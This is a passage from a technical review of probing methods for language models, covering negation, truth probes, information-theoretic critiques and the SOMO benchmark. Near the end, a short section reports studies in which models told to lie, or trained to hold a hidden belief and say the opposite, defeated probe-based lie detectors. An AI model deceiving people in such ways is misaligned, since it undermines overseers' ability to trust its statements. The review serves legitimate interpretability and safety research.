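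Suppose 16 sentences, each with one of two possible labels, are sent in blocks of 4, 4 and 8. After 4 examples, a probe on model A gives each correct label a probability of 75%, while a probe on model B is still at 50%. After 8 examples, both reach 95%.

| | First 4 labels | Next 4 labels | Last 8 labels | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 4 bits | 1.7 bits | 0.6 bits | 6.3 bits |
| Model B | 4 bits | 4 bits | 0.6 bits | 8.6 bits |

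The two probes end up equally good, but the property was easier to learn from model A. Without any probe, the labels would take 16 bits to encode, so the compression ratio is about 2.6 for A and 1.9 for B.

On ELMo, this measure separated real from random tags much better than accuracy did. (Layer 0 is the word vectors, before any context.)

| ELMo layer | Accuracy, real tags | Accuracy, random tags | Length, real tags | Length, random tags |
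|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 93.7% | 96.3% | 173 kilobits | 302 kilobits |
| 1 | 97.5% | 91.9% | 96 kilobits | 515 kilobits |
| 2 | 97.3% | 89.4% | 115 kilobits | 717 kilobits |

At layer 0, the probe was more accurate on random tags than on real ones, but the random tags took far more bits to encode. The table doesn't show clearly which layer represents parts of speech best, because real tags have the shortest code at layer 1, but the gap between real and random tags is widest at layer 2, where selectivity is also highest.

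Description length is good at exposing memorisation, but not reliance on an easy cue. A probe needs very few examples to learn to detect "not", so a probe that relies on that word will have a short description length.

### Information that a probe can use

Pimentel and colleagues raised a more basic objection, which comes from a theorem called the data-processing inequality. If *X* is the property, *Y* the sentence and *f*(*Y*) the activations that a model computes from it, then:

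*I*(*X*; *Y*) ≥ *I*(*X*; *f*(*Y*))

Mutual information is the number of bits that one thing reveals about another. Processing a sentence can lose information about a property but never add any. Pimentel and colleagues conclude that BERT's activations cannot contain more information about a property such as grammar than the sentence itself. If probes are supposed to measure information, the most they could show is that BERT has not lost any.

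The four soup descriptions show what is missing from this picture. Give each phrase two digits, the first for whether it contains "not" and the second for whether its adjective is positive:

| Phrase | Contains "not" | Positive adjective | Positive meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| good | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| not good | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| bad | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| not bad | 1 | 0 | 1 |

The first two digits determine the meaning, so they contain one full bit of information about it. But a linear classifier, which adds up weighted digits and compares the total with a threshold, can get at most three of the four phrases right from those two digits. If a model computes the last column, a linear classifier can get all four right. The model has added no information, but it has put the information into a form that a linear classifier can use. For negation, this conversion is the composition that researchers are trying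 to find.

*A Bayesian Framework for Information-Theoretic Probing* (2021) formalizes this reply. It defines information relative to a learner that has seen a limited number of examples, and proves that the data-processing inequality does not hold for information defined this way. Processing a sentence can therefore increase the information such a learner gets from it.

The choice of probe depends on what researchers want to measure. A large MLP gives a better estimate of everything the activations contain, but it may combine "not" and "bad" itself, so a linear probe is a better test of whether the model has already combined them. However, a linear probe can miss information that the rest of the model can use, because the MLPs in later layers can also combine two separate signals. If a linear probe cannot find the meaning of "not bad" in layer 10, layer 11 may still be able to compute it.

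### Layer, position and averaging

Odonnat, Gnassounou and colleagues (2026) show in *Probing Transformer Representations Layer by Layer, Module by Module* how much it matters where in a recent model a probe reads. They trained linear probes on nine Qwen3, Llama 3 and Gemma 3 models for 24 tasks, such as judging sentiment or sorting news by topic, none specifically about negation. They compared probes that read from the usual place, the residual stream after the last layer, with probes that read about 60% of the way through the network, where the model has just rescaled the vector before passing it to an MLP.

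They then ranked two Gemma models, each read in both places, against seven models designed or adapted to produce vectors for such tasks, for a total of 11 entries.

| Model | Where the probe read | Average accuracy | Place in the ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | After the last layer | 61.5% | 9th |
| Gemma 3 12B | 60% depth, before the MLP | 64.2% | 3rd |
| Gemma 3 4B | After the last layer | 60.9% | 11th |
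| Gemma 3 4B | 60% depth, before the MLP | 63.1% | 4th |

The models themselves did not change. The jump looks dramatic because the entries were so close that two or three points of accuracy were enough to pass several of them. The researchers also chose the 60% point using results from these same models and tasks, which probably makes it look slightly better than it is. Across the nine models, moving there raised average accuracy by 10.9 points on a set of Polish reviews but lowered it by 2.2 points on sorting tweets by topic.

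Reading the residual stream at the same depth helped much less, raising Gemma 3 12B's average by only about 1 point. Rescaling a vector adds no information, so part of the advantage probably comes from making the information easier for the classifier to use.

This casts doubt on comparisons that probe every model at the last layer. Waldis, Perlitz and colleagues, in *Holmes A Benchmark to Assess the Linguistic Competence of Language Models*, probed the last layer of 59 models on 208 datasets, including some on negation. They concluded that left-to-right models encode language less well than models like BERT. Models like BERT beat other models 52% of the time, compared with 21% for left-to-right models of similar size. They attribute the difference to left-to-right models being unable to use later words. But the last layer of a left-to-right model is used to predict the next word, and Odonnat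 and colleagues found that probes worked poorly there in all nine models they tested. Some of the difference may therefore be due to the choice of layer.

The choice of token alone can determine a probe's result. BERT places a special marker before each sentence, and researchers often use the marker's vector as a summary of the sentence. Before the first layer, that vector contains no information about the sentence, so Bhattacharya and colleagues' probes scored 50% on it. In a test of agreement between words like "this" and "books", accuracy at the marker also dropped suddenly at layer 5. The numbers in the vectors were very small at that layer, which made the classifier harder to train, so the drop doesn't necessarily mean that BERT had lost the information.

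Zhou et al. and Yoon et al. found that in left-to-right models, the signal for negation moves from one token to another as it passes through the layers. A probe at a fixed token may therefore detect it at one depth and miss it at another. Averaging over all tokens avoids having to choose one, but it dilutes the signal. If negation changes the vector of only one token in 20, the average changes by a twentieth as much.

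Some variation in probe accuracy comes from the probe rather than the model. In *Does BERT Rediscover a Classical NLP Pipeline?*, Niu, Lu and Penn re-examined claims about which of BERT's layers handle grammar and which handle meaning. For tense, accuracy at layers 6 and 11 had differed by only 0.3 points. They also point to earlier experiments in which probes sometimes did worse when they could read an extra layer. The extra layer could not have removed information, so the probes must have generalised less well.

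### A probing study of negation

Singh, Goel and colleagues applied several of these ideas to Kassner and Schütze's sentences in *Probing Negation in Language Models*. They tested RoBERTa, a similar model named DeBERTa, and BERTNOT, a version of BERT trained further to stop it giving the same answer when "not" is added. They averaged the activations over each sentence and trained linear probes on these averages to detect whether the sentence contained "not". They used only 500 examples to limit memorisation by the probes.

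At the last layer, Singh and colleagues' probes were right at least 98% of the time. These probes read an average over the sentence, which includes the vector for "not" itself, so an untrained network might do nearly as well, but Singh and colleagues did not test one. Kletz and colleagues' probes did much worse, but they read single tokens and excluded "not".

They checked whether the probes responded specifically to "not" by replacing it with "actually" or a random three-letter string. A probe specific to "not" should drop to about 50% accuracy, because it would label every sentence affirmative. All three probes fell to about that level with the random string. With "actually", accuracy was 53% for RoBERTa, 65% for DeBERTa and 81% for BERTNOT. The BERTNOT probe was evidently detecting something broader than "not". If it still got nearly all the affirmative sentences right, it must have labelled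 over 60% of the sentences with "actually" as negated.

The next test required the model to combine two pieces of information. Singh and colleagues joined each sentence to itself or to its negation, as in "Germany is a member of NATO. Germany is not a member of NATO." The probe had to separate pairs that agree from pairs that contradict. A pair agrees when both sentences contain "not" or neither does, so a linear probe that had only the two separate signals could not get more than 75%. The probes scored 90% to 98%, so the models must have done some of the combining.

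Singh and colleagues' test does not establish their conclusion that the models can reason about contradiction, because the probe could have relied on the number of negations. Every contradictory pair contained exactly one "not", and every agreeing pair contained none or two. The test had no pairs about different facts, such as "Germany is a member of NATO. Paris is not in Spain", which would contain one "not" without any contradiction.

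Their last experiment shows how the choice of classifier can change the verdict. They trained probes to say whether a factual sentence was true, with 7,000 affirmative and 7,000 negated examples. On RoBERTa, a linear probe scored 68% on new affirmative sentences and 66% on negated ones, while an MLP scored 85% on both. The MLP's result suggests that RoBERTa represents whether a negated sentence is true. But a probe could also get there by detecting "not", judging the sentence as if "not" were absent, and reversing the answer. The probes were about 98.5% accurate at the first step, and an MLP trained only on affirmative sentences was 85% accurate at the second. If the errors are independent, doing both steps would give the right answer whenever both are right or both are wrong:

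0.985 × 0.85 + 0.015 × 0.15 ≈ 84%

That is almost exactly what the MLP achieved, so there is no need to suppose that RoBERTa had combined the two signals itself.

Singh and colleagues explain the linear probe's score in a similar way, since a linear rule can score up to 75% using two separate signals. This explanation fits less well because, with clean signals, such a rule would score well on one polarity and at chance on the other, but the probe did about equally well on both. RoBERTa's activations may therefore weakly encode the combined judgement.

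### Encoded but not needed

Even a well-controlled probe does not show whether the model uses the information the probe finds. Ravichander and colleagues tested this by taking a large set of sentence pairs for the inference task and training networks only on those in which both main verbs were in the past tense. Tense never varied in these pairs, so it could not help the networks label them. The researchers trained a second group of networks on an equally large sample with mixed tenses, then probed both groups for tense.

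In one type of network, the probe for tense scored 82.8% when tense had been useless in training and 82.9% when it had varied. The results were similar for whether the subject or object was singular or plural. Ready-made word vectors seem to explain much of this accuracy, since it fell to about 60% when the researchers started from random vectors instead. Even then, the probe scored about the same on both groups of networks.

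They also used an artificial task on strings of letters. The network had to determine whether two strings began with the same letter, while the researchers inserted a "c" at random into half of the strings. The "c" was noise, yet a probe could detect it well above chance. Smaller networks encoded it less well, which makes sense because a network with spare capacity is under little pressure to discard information.

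None of these networks were transformers, but the same logic applies to transformers. A model can encode "not" simply because "not" was in the input, so a probe that finds it doesn't show that the model uses it. But a model cannot use information it does not have, so a probe's failure would be very informative if researchers could be sure that the information was missing and not just hard to read.

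### Probe scores and behaviour in 32 models

If probes measure knowledge that models rely on, models with higher probe scores should do better on tasks that require that knowledge. In *Mechanisms vs. Outcomes*, Agarwal, Jian and colleagues (2025) tested this for grammar in 32 models of up to 8 billion parameters. They trained three kinds of linear probe to recover which words in a sentence depend on which others. They then measured how often each model gave a higher probability to the grammatical sentence in a minimal pair, such as the one with "donate" rather than "donates" after "The guests who conceal every waiter".

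None of the three probe scores significantly predicted overall accuracy on the minimal pairs, and the best explained about 5% of the differences between models. Only one of 13 types of grammatical pattern, the matching of words like "himself" to an earlier noun, was significantly linked to any of the probes. Even that link is doubtful, because a control probe trained to recover similarities in word meaning, not grammar, also predicted success on one set of grammatical pairs.

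The researchers also tested whether the probe's success was linked to the model's within each model, using four difficult sets of sentence pairs. For "The guests who conceal every waiter donate", a model presumably needs to connect "guests" with "donate". The probe succeeded if it found the crucial connection, and the model succeeded if it preferred the right sentence. On three of the sets, both succeeded or both failed only 40% to 60% of the time for most models, which is about as often as unrelated results would match. For example, if the probe were right 70% of the time and the model 60%, with no link between them, they would agree in 54% of cases.

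The comparison across models is less conclusive than it sounds, because their overall accuracies were fairly close, which makes any relationship hard to detect. For the best-fitting probe, a score 10 points higher went with an accuracy 1.3 points higher. The reported *p*-value of 0.117 implies a 95% confidence interval from about −0.4 to 3 points, so a modest link is still possible. The models may also use a different kind of grammatical structure from the one linguists trained the probes to find. Still, the results are a good reason not to substitute a probe score for testing behaviour.

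### Removing what the probe found

A more direct way to test whether a model uses some information is to remove it. Elazar and colleagues introduced a method for doing this, called amnesic probing, in 2020. Suppose an activation consists of the two numbers (3, 4), and a linear probe for "not" reads only the first. Setting that number to zero gives (0, 4), and the probe can no longer detect "not". Other directions in a real model may carry the same information, so researchers train a new probe on what is left and repeat the removal until no linear probe succeeds. They then run the rest of the model on the altered activations and see whether its predictions change. *A Primer in BERTology* (2020), a review of research on BERT, reports that, by this test, BERT does rely on information about parts of speech when it predicts words.

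Removing any direction from a network can damage it, so the fair comparison is with removing the same number of random directions. The direction that carries "not" may also carry something else, such as how surprising the sentence is, so the loss of either could explain a fall in accuracy. Ravichander and colleagues therefore place more trust in a result where accuracy does not fall. If a model does its task just as well after the information is removed, the information was not necessary for the task, but if it does worse, the property itself may still not have been important.

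It is also hard to be sure that the information is gone. Ravichander and colleagues tried to train networks to suppress a property but did not fully succeed. Removing every direction that a linear probe can use still leaves combinations that an MLP in a later layer might read. Agarwal and colleagues cite a 2021 study by Tucker and colleagues that used a similar method. Erasing what a probe had found changed models' behaviour in predictable ways, but not consistently across models or probes.

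## Whether truth probes survive negation

A truth probe is a classifier trained to separate true statements, such as "The city of Paris is in France", from false ones, such as "The city of Paris is in Japan". It usually uses the model's activations near the end of each sentence. If it also works on new topics, the model seems to represent truth in general and not just facts about cities. Researchers hope to use truth probes to detect when a model states something it represents as false.

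Negation is a hard test for these probes because it reverses a statement's truth value and changes little else. "The city of Paris is not in France" differs by one word from "The city of Paris is in France." A probe might have learned only that "Paris" and "France" go together, in which case it would label both sentences true. A probe that tracks how likely the text is could also fail on negated sentences. *The Geometry of Truth* (Marks and Tegmark, 2023) compared the truth of statements with the log probability that Llama 2 70B gave them. The correlation was 0.85 for affirmative sentences about cities and −0.63 for negated ones. For sentences about the meanings of Spanish words, the correlations were 0.95 and −0.89.

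A probe that tracks truth should be about equally accurate on affirmative and negated sentences. A probe that tracks association or likelihood should score below chance on negated sentences, because it will tend to label the true ones false.

### Probes that do worse than guessing

In *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, Levinstein and Herrmann (2023) found below-chance scores when they tested a truth probe on negated sentences, about half of which were true. They had rebuilt a probe that Azaria and Mitchell introduced earlier that year, an MLP trained on affirmative statements about animals, cities, companies, chemical elements, scientific facts and inventions. They trained it on activations from LLaMA 30B, a 60-layer model from Meta, and always tested it on a topic it had not seen.

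| Test sentences | Layer 52 | Layer 56 | Layer 60 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scientific facts | 81.0% | 82.1% | 82.6% |
| Negated facts | 37.3% | 37.3% | 40.8% |
| Negated facts, after extra training | 60.1% | 56.8% | 52.6% |
| Companies | 74.2% | 76.6% | 72.2% |
| Negated companies | 43.1% | 46.0% | 55.5% |
| Negated companies, after extra training | 59.6% | 62.9% | 56.7% |

Levinstein and Herrmann also trained the probes on the affirmative versions of the test sentences and the negated sentences from the other topic. The probes still did poorly. Levinstein and Herrmann concluded that the probes had probably learned some feature that correlates with truth in the training data but not elsewhere.

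One candidate they list is "true and contains no negation". A probe using that feature would label every negated sentence false and score about 50%. Scores of 37% are more consistent with a feature whose link to truth partly reverses under negation, such as association.

The retraining was also a weak test. For scientific facts, the probes learned from 550 negated sentences and roughly 16,000 affirmative ones, so only about 3% of their training data was negated. The researchers also probed only three layers, all near the end of the model, where probes often work less well than in the middle.

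They also tried contrast-consistent search, or CCS, a method from Burns and colleagues that needs no true or false labels. It uses pairs made up of a statement and its negation. If *p*₊ and *p*₋ are the probe's scores for the two, training minimises:

(1 − *p*₊ − *p*₋)² + min(*p*₊, *p*₋)²

The first term requires the scores of a claim and its negation to add up to 1, as their probabilities should. The second stops the probe from scoring everything 0.5. But a probe that gives every affirmative sentence 1 and every negated sentence 0 also satisfies both terms perfectly, without using any information about truth.

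The probes Levinstein and Herrmann tested mostly separated affirmative sentences from negated ones, rather than true from false. They scored only 50% to 57%, and at the last layer their average output was 0.968 for affirmative sentences and 0.035 for negated ones. Burns and colleagues had tried to prevent this by rescaling the activations so that both groups had the same mean and spread. Levinstein and Herrmann did the same, but the probes still separated the two groups.

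### Training on statements and their negations

Marks and Tegmark changed the training data to address the suspicion about association. They wrote 1,496 simple sentences about cities and negated each one. Association goes with truth in the affirmative sentences and with falsehood in the negated ones. A probe trained on both sets therefore cannot rely on association, and the direction it finds should be closer to truth.

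Adding negated sentences about cities to the training data improved the probes' average accuracy on other datasets. Most of the gain was on negated sentences about Spanish words, so what the probes learned about "not" carried over to a different topic. Probes also transferred better between topics in the 13- and 70-billion-parameter versions of Llama 2 than in the 7-billion-parameter version.

The researchers then tested whether the model uses these directions. They showed it two statements labelled TRUE or FALSE, followed by an unlabelled third statement about a Spanish word, and shifted the activations at the end of the third statement along the probe's direction. A score of 0 means the shift had no effect on the label the model gave, and a score of 1 means it made the model label false statements TRUE as confidently as it labels true ones, or the reverse. The table gives results for their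 simplest probe, which takes the difference between the average activation for true statements and the average for false ones.

| Training sentences | 13B, false to true | 13B, true to false | 70B, false to true | 70B, true to false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cities | 0.77 | 0.90 | 0.58 | 0.89 |
| Cities and their negations | 0.85 | 0.97 | 0.81 | 0.95 |
| "*x* is larger than *y*" | 0.71 | 0.79 | 0.67 | 1.01 |
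| "Larger than" and "smaller than" | 0.26 | 0.53 | 0.66 | 1.03 |
| Likely and unlikely text | 0.70 | 0.54 | 0.68 | 0.27 |

These effects are large, and adding negated statements about cities increased them. But adding opposites to the number comparisons did not help, and in the smaller model it made the direction much less effective. Marks and Tegmark could not explain this.

The probes in the last row were trained on nonfactual text whose final word was either likely or unlikely, yet their directions still changed many of the model's answers. That is a reason to read the other rows cautiously, since the test used only affirmative statements, and for Spanish words likelihood and truth are almost the same thing. The experiment is good evidence that the model uses what these probes find, but it doesn't show that the model uses it to judge negated sentences.

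### One direction for truth and one that flips

It was still unclear whether a model has one truth direction for all sentences or separate ones for affirmative and negated sentences. In *Truth is Universal*, Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler (2024) proposed two directions, *G* and *P*. *G* points from false to true in both kinds of sentence. *P* does the same in affirmative sentences but points from true to false in negated ones.

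Let *t* be +1 for a true sentence and −1 for a false one, and let *p* be +1 for an affirmative sentence and −1 for a negated one. After subtracting the average for the topic, the activation is roughly:

*a* = *t*(*G* + *pP*)

In affirmative sentences *p* is always +1, so every true sentence has the activation *G* + *P* and every false one −(*G* + *P*). A probe trained only on these will point along *G* + *P*. Its score for a new sentence is the dot product of that direction with the activation. If *G* and *P* are at right angles, the products of one with the other are zero, which leaves:

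(*G* + *P*) · *a* = *t*(|*G*|² + *p*|*P*|²)

For a negated sentence, the score is *t*(|*G*|² − |*P*|²). When *P* is longer than *G*, the bracket is negative, so the probe labels true negated sentences as false and false ones as true. The table shows this for the invented lengths |*G*| = 1 and |*P*| = 1.5, with a positive score meaning "true".

| Sentence | *t* | *p* | Score | Probe's answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
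| Paris is in France | +1 | +1 | +3.25 | True, correct |
| Paris is in Japan | −1 | +1 | −3.25 | False, correct |
| Paris is not in Japan | +1 | −1 | −1.25 | False, wrong |
| Paris is not in France | −1 | −1 | +1.25 | True, wrong |

The probe scores 100% on affirmative sentences and 0% on negated ones, although *G* separates true from false perfectly in both. The activations contain the information, but the probe fails on negated sentences because its training data didn't distinguish *G* from *P*.

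Real activations are noisy, so real scores are less extreme. Suppose noise adds a random amount, with a standard deviation of 3.7, to each score in the table. The probe would then be right 81% of the time on affirmative sentences and 37% on negated ones, the same accuracies as Levinstein and Herrmann's probes for scientific facts at layer 52. This shows that 37% is compatible with a model that represents the truth of negated sentences. It is not evidence that LLaMA 30B works this way, since one can match many such pairs of accuracies by adjusting the noise and the length of *P*.

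Training on equal numbers of affirmative and negated sentences repairs the probe. By the same equation, the difference between the average true and false activations is 2(*G* + *P*) for affirmative sentences and 2(*G* − *P*) for negated ones, so with equal numbers of each, *P* cancels and the probe points along *G*. If a share *q* of the training sentences is negated, the probe points along *G* + (1 − 2*q*)*P*. With the lengths above, it gets negated sentences backwards until *q* passes 28%. The MLPs in the earlier study did better than this with about 3% negated sentences, presumably because they could learn more from a few examples than a simple difference between averages can, but their training data was still far from balanced.

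Bürger and colleagues estimated *G* and *P* from layer 12 of Llama 3 8B, using affirmative and negated sentences on six topics. When they trained on five topics and tested on the sixth, *G* classified both kinds of sentence well. *P* did well on affirmative sentences but scored near zero on negated ones, as the account predicts. They found the same structure in Gemma 7B and Llama 2 13B.

They also built a new truth probe from *G*, which was right 93.9% of the time on unseen topics. Ordinary logistic regression trained on the same balanced data scored 94.5%, so the balanced data seems to matter more than the new method, at least for simple sentences. CCS scored 82.3%. The new probe did better than logistic regression on sentences joined by "and" or "or" (75.1% against 70.2%) and on lies that the model told in role-play (95% against 79%). The role-play test included only 49 clear lies and 55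 clearly truthful replies.

### Should a model need the repair?

One can object that a probe should not need balanced training data if the model has a single, stable notion of truth. If the model represents "Paris is in France" and "Paris is not in Japan" as true in the same way, a probe trained on affirmative sentences should also work on negated ones. The need for balanced data would then show that the model's notion of truth is fragmented, and that the researchers are combining the fragments into a better one.

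Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Probing the Geometry of Truth*, give this objection some support. In eight Llama models, they trained four kinds of probe on affirmative sentences about six topics and tested them on the negations. They counted a topic as a success if the probe scored a true sentence higher than a false one more than half the time.

| Model | Topics on which the probes succeeded |
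|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B, with or without chat training | 0 of 6 |
| Llama 2 13B, with or without chat training | 4 of 6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, with or without instruction tuning | 4 of 6 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 5 of 6 |
| Llama 3.1 70B Instruct | 6 of 6 |

The different kinds of probe gave similar results in most of these models, so Bao and colleagues argue that the inconsistency comes from the weaker models, not the probes. Their standard for success is low, since a probe barely better than guessing would meet it. In terms of the equation, it requires only that *G* be longer than *P*. The table therefore suggests that *G* is longer than *P* on more topics in more capable models, but not that *P* disappears.

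Marks and Tegmark saw a similar change within a single model. In the early layers of Llama 2 13B, the directions separating true from false cities were opposite for affirmative and negated sentences. Further on, they were at right angles, and by layer 15 they were roughly aligned. The equation explains all three stages. The two directions are *G* + *P* and *G* − *P*, and the cosine of the angle between them is:

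(|*G*|² − |*P*|²) / (|*G*|² + |*P*|²)

This is close to −1 when *P* dominates, 0 when *P* and *G* are equal, and close to 1 when *G* dominates. Llama 2 13B seems to compute something like association first and the truth of the whole sentence later.

That makes the objection less convincing for the stronger models. *P* encodes whether the sentence would be true without its "not", which a model probably has to work out before it can apply the negation. Someone who knows that "Paris is not in France" is false also knows that Paris is in France, and that doesn't make their notion of truth fragmented. A model can likewise represent both whether the full sentence is true and whether it would be true without the "not". A probe trained only on affirmative sentences can't tell these apart, because in those sentences they are always the same.

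The objection is stronger for the smallest model, Llama 2 7B. Bao and colleagues found little separation between true and false sentences in this model on any topic except Spanish words, even when they looked at affirmative and negated sentences together. The failure there may reflect a real gap in the model's representations.

Balancing the training data for negation keeps a probe from confusing truth with association, but Levinstein and Herrmann list other features the probe could still be tracking, such as "true and commonly believed" or "true and easy to verify online". Researchers can label only statements whose truth they are sure of, and nearly all of those are also commonly believed or easy to check.

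### Truth as an exclusive-or

The exclusive-or of two features is true when exactly one of them is true. The truth of a sentence with or without "not" is the exclusive-or of the features "the claim without 'not' is true" and "the sentence contains 'not'". "Paris is not in Japan" is true because it has only the second feature, while "Paris is not in France" is false because it has both.

As with the soup descriptions, a linear classifier given only the two separate features can get at most three of the four combinations right, or 75%. Logistic regression on Llama 3 8B's activations scored 94.5% on unseen topics, so the model must have partly combined the features itself. This is some of the best evidence against a gap in composition, although the sentences were short and mostly followed fixed templates.

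But some researchers argue that models linearly encode the exclusive-or of almost any two features, even when the model has no use for the combination. If so, a linear probe could find the truth of negated sentences even if the model never uses it. Others thought this very unlikely because the number of combinations grows so quickly, with 20 features having more than a million combinations of any size.

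An informal experiment with Llama 2 13B supported the surprising claim. It used the sentences about cities and their negations, with "Alice:" in front of half of them and "Bob:" in front of the rest. Tracking whether exactly one of "Alice" and "not" appears has no obvious use for a model, yet a linear probe could detect this almost perfectly. When the experimenter shuffled the model's weights, a probe could still detect each word but reached at most 75% accuracy on the combination. The near-perfect result therefore depended on something the model had learned rather than random mixing.

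Such combinations are probably not all as strong as the features themselves, because truth probes would then almost never transfer. A probe trained on sentences that begin with "Alice:" could not distinguish truth from the exclusive-or of truth and "Alice", just as a probe trained on affirmative sentences cannot distinguish *G* from *P*. It would learn an equal mixture of the two and score 50% on sentences that begin with "Bob:". In the experiment, probes transferred easily from Alice to Bob but much less well from affirmative to negated sentences.

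The likely explanation is that accidental combinations are present but weak. The exclusive-or of "Alice" and "not" accounted for much less of the variation in the activations than either word did. There is a reason for *P* to be strong, however, because the truth of the claim without "not" is useful to the model. It is not settled why accidental combinations exist at all. One suggestion is that many useful features each correlate slightly with the combination, and a probe can add up these slight correlations.

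This debate also leaves some doubt about *G*. It could itself mix truth with other combinations that involve a feature held constant in training, such as the exclusive-or of truth and "the text is in French". A probe along *G* would then get worse on French sentences, just as a probe trained on affirmative sentences gets worse on negated ones.

### Replacing "not" with nonsense

Sadiekh, Ericheva and Agarwal returned to CCS in *Polarity-Aware Probing for Quantifying Latent Alignment in Language Models* (AAAI 2026) and added a check on whether negation makes a difference. They used pairs of harmful and safe claims, such as a stereotype and its denial, instead of plain facts. They added "Yes" or "No" to each statement and trained a linear CCS probe on 16 models with up to 9 billion parameters.

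If *s* is the probe's score for the safe statement and *h* its score for the harmful one, with the subscript showing whether "Yes" or "No" follows, their contradiction index is:

*s*(yes) × *h*(yes) + *s*(no) × *h*(no)

The index is 0 if the probe fully accepts one statement and fully rejects the other, 1 if it fully accepts both or fully rejects both, and 0.5 if it scores both at 0.5. A second measure, polar consistency, checks whether the probe rejects the harmful statement as strongly as it accepts the safe one.

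Neither measure depends on which statement the probe accepts, so a probe that always accepted the one without "not" would score perfectly on both. Two features of the study reduce this concern. "Not" appeared in 52.8% of the harmful statements and 47.5% of the safe ones, so a probe relying on that word alone would tell them apart only about 53% of the time. The study also included only models whose probes reached at least 62.5% accuracy in some group of layers.

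The main control replaced "not" with the meaningless string "ttt". In the larger models, this changed the contradiction index by 0.322 on average and polar consistency by 0.274. Switching between negated pairs and pairs with more varied wording changed these measures by only 0.073 and 0.030. A probe that only detected an extra word could have used "ttt" equally well, so the larger models evidently treated "not" as more than an extra word.

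The results for smaller models are hard to interpret because their probes rarely worked. Only 1.6% of their layers reached 75% accuracy, compared with 28% in the larger models. Harmful claims differ from safe ones in tone as well as truth, so the study is better evidence of whether models register negation than of whether they represent truth in general.

### What comes before the sentence

Most truth probes read isolated sentences. *Truth-value judgment in language models* (Schouten, Bloem and colleagues, 2024) tested how probes respond when another sentence comes first. For example, a prompt might state that "Four children are playing in some water" is a correct description of a picture, and then that "The children are wet" is also correct. The researchers changed "correct" to "incorrect" in the first sentence, replaced that sentence with an unrelated one or with random characters, or removed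 it.

A model could reasonably treat the negated version in two ways. It could accept what the text says, in which case rejecting the first sentence should not make the second more likely, or it could rely on its own judgement of whether the children are in the water, in which case "correct" and "incorrect" should make no difference. The researchers measure departures from each pattern as a multiple of the effect of the affirmed sentence.

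Suppose a probe gives "The children are wet" a score of 0.4 with nothing before it, 0.8 after the affirmed sentence and 0.7 after the negated one (invented numbers). The affirmed sentence adds 0.4. Under the first pattern, the negated sentence should add nothing, but it adds 0.3, so the error is 0.3 / 0.4, or 0.75. Under the second, the scores after the two sentences should match, but they differ by 0.1, so the error is 0.1 / 0.4, or 0.25. This probe behaves more as if the word "incorrect" had little effect on the model. No probe that responds to the affirmed sentence can have zero error on both patterns.

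In versions of Llama 2 and OLMo with 7 and 13 billion parameters, the probes generally responded to relevant context, but often also to irrelevant context. The kinds of error varied with the layer, the model and the data. When Schouten and colleagues shifted the activations for the first sentence along the probe's direction, this affected the second sentence's position along the same direction. The models therefore seem to use these directions when drawing inferences, although probably not only these.

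A truth probe that passes a negation test can still fail when a model has a reason to say something false. *Did you lie?* (Cooney, 2026) tested four lie detectors, including two probes, on 31 open models with up to a trillion parameters. When a prompt told the models to lie, all four detectors worked better on more capable models. But both probes did much worse on 13 models trained to hold a hidden belief and say the opposite.

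von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, had three models play characters who believe false things, such as conspiracy theorists, and collected 8,916 of their answers. Many of the eight probes they tested failed, particularly when the true and false answers came from the same character. When only the false answers come from a conspiracy theorist, a probe can succeed by recognising the character, much as a probe trained on affirmative sentences can succeed by recognising that "Paris" and "France" go together.

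## Detecting an out-of-place word in a sentence

The best-known test of whether models notice an out-of-place word is Semantic Odd Man Out (SOMO), by Conneau and colleagues. In this test, which includes the "reunite" sentence, a trained probe has to detect replaced words from a network's sentence vectors. SOMO has the same weakness as truth probes, which can succeed by tracking something other than truth. A network with random weights scored higher on SOMO than BERT later did, so a high score may have little to do with meaning.

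### How SOMO works

Conneau and colleagues took sentences of 5 to 28 words from a collection of novels and replaced a random noun or verb in half of them. For instance, they changed "ploy" to "spoonful" in a sentence ending "I wanted to know if it was real or a ploy".

A replaced word would be easy to spot if it formed a rare pair with a neighbouring word. The researchers therefore chose replacements that form pairs about as common as the original ones, so "a spoonful" should be roughly as frequent as "a ploy". They used 100,000 sentences for training, 10,000 for tuning the probe and 10,000 for testing. No sentence appears in both its original and its altered form. No word is used as a replacement in both the training and test sentences, so memorising the replacements doesn't help the probe.

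Random replacement words sometimes fit the sentence. In one of their own examples, the researchers changed "cork" to "onion", giving "He pulled out the large round onion and saw the amber balm inside", which they admit is arguably no odder than the original. Perone, Silveira and Paula (2018), in *Evaluation of sentence embeddings in downstream and linguistic probing tasks*, quote another altered sentence that reads normally, "Tomas surmised as well".

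Conneau and colleagues measured how well people do by asking online workers whether 1,000 of the test sentences were acceptable. They collected at least ten judgments per sentence, but kept only those from workers who had rated at least ten control sentences and got 90% of them right. This left an average of 2.5 judgments per sentence. The majority verdict matched the label 81.2% of the time, which they treat as a reasonable upper bound.

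### A random network did as well as trained ones

The researchers mostly tested BiLSTMs, an older design that reads a sentence word by word in both directions and produces a vector at each word. Two common ways to turn these vectors into one for the whole sentence are to take the network's last state or to use max pooling, which takes the largest value in each dimension across all the words. The researchers also tested a convolutional network, which combines neighbouring words in small windows and then uses max pooling.

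They trained each design on seven tasks, including translation, parsing and natural language inference, and left one copy untrained. All the networks started from the same ready-made word vectors. The last column of the table shows each score rescaled so that chance (50%) is 0% and human accuracy (81.2%) is 100%.

| Sentence vector | SOMO accuracy | Rescaled |
|---|---|---|
| Average of the word vectors | 54.2% | 13% |
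| BiLSTM, last state, untrained | 51.1% | 4% |
| BiLSTM, last state, trained | 49.6% to 55.6% | −1% to 18% |
| BiLSTM, max pooling, untrained | 73.3% | 75% |
| BiLSTM, max pooling, trained on inference | 62.1% | 39% |
| BiLSTM, max pooling, trained on the other tasks | 73.2% to 73.6% | 74% to 76% |
| Convolutional, untrained | 61.4% | 37% |
| Convolutional, trained | 66.1% to 73.5% | 52% to 75% |

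For the BiLSTM, pooling mattered far more than training. Switching from the last state to max pooling added 22 points to the untrained network's score, while the best training task added another 0.3. With a linear probe, training did not help. The untrained network scored 73.0%, and the versions trained on translation scored 70% to 72%.

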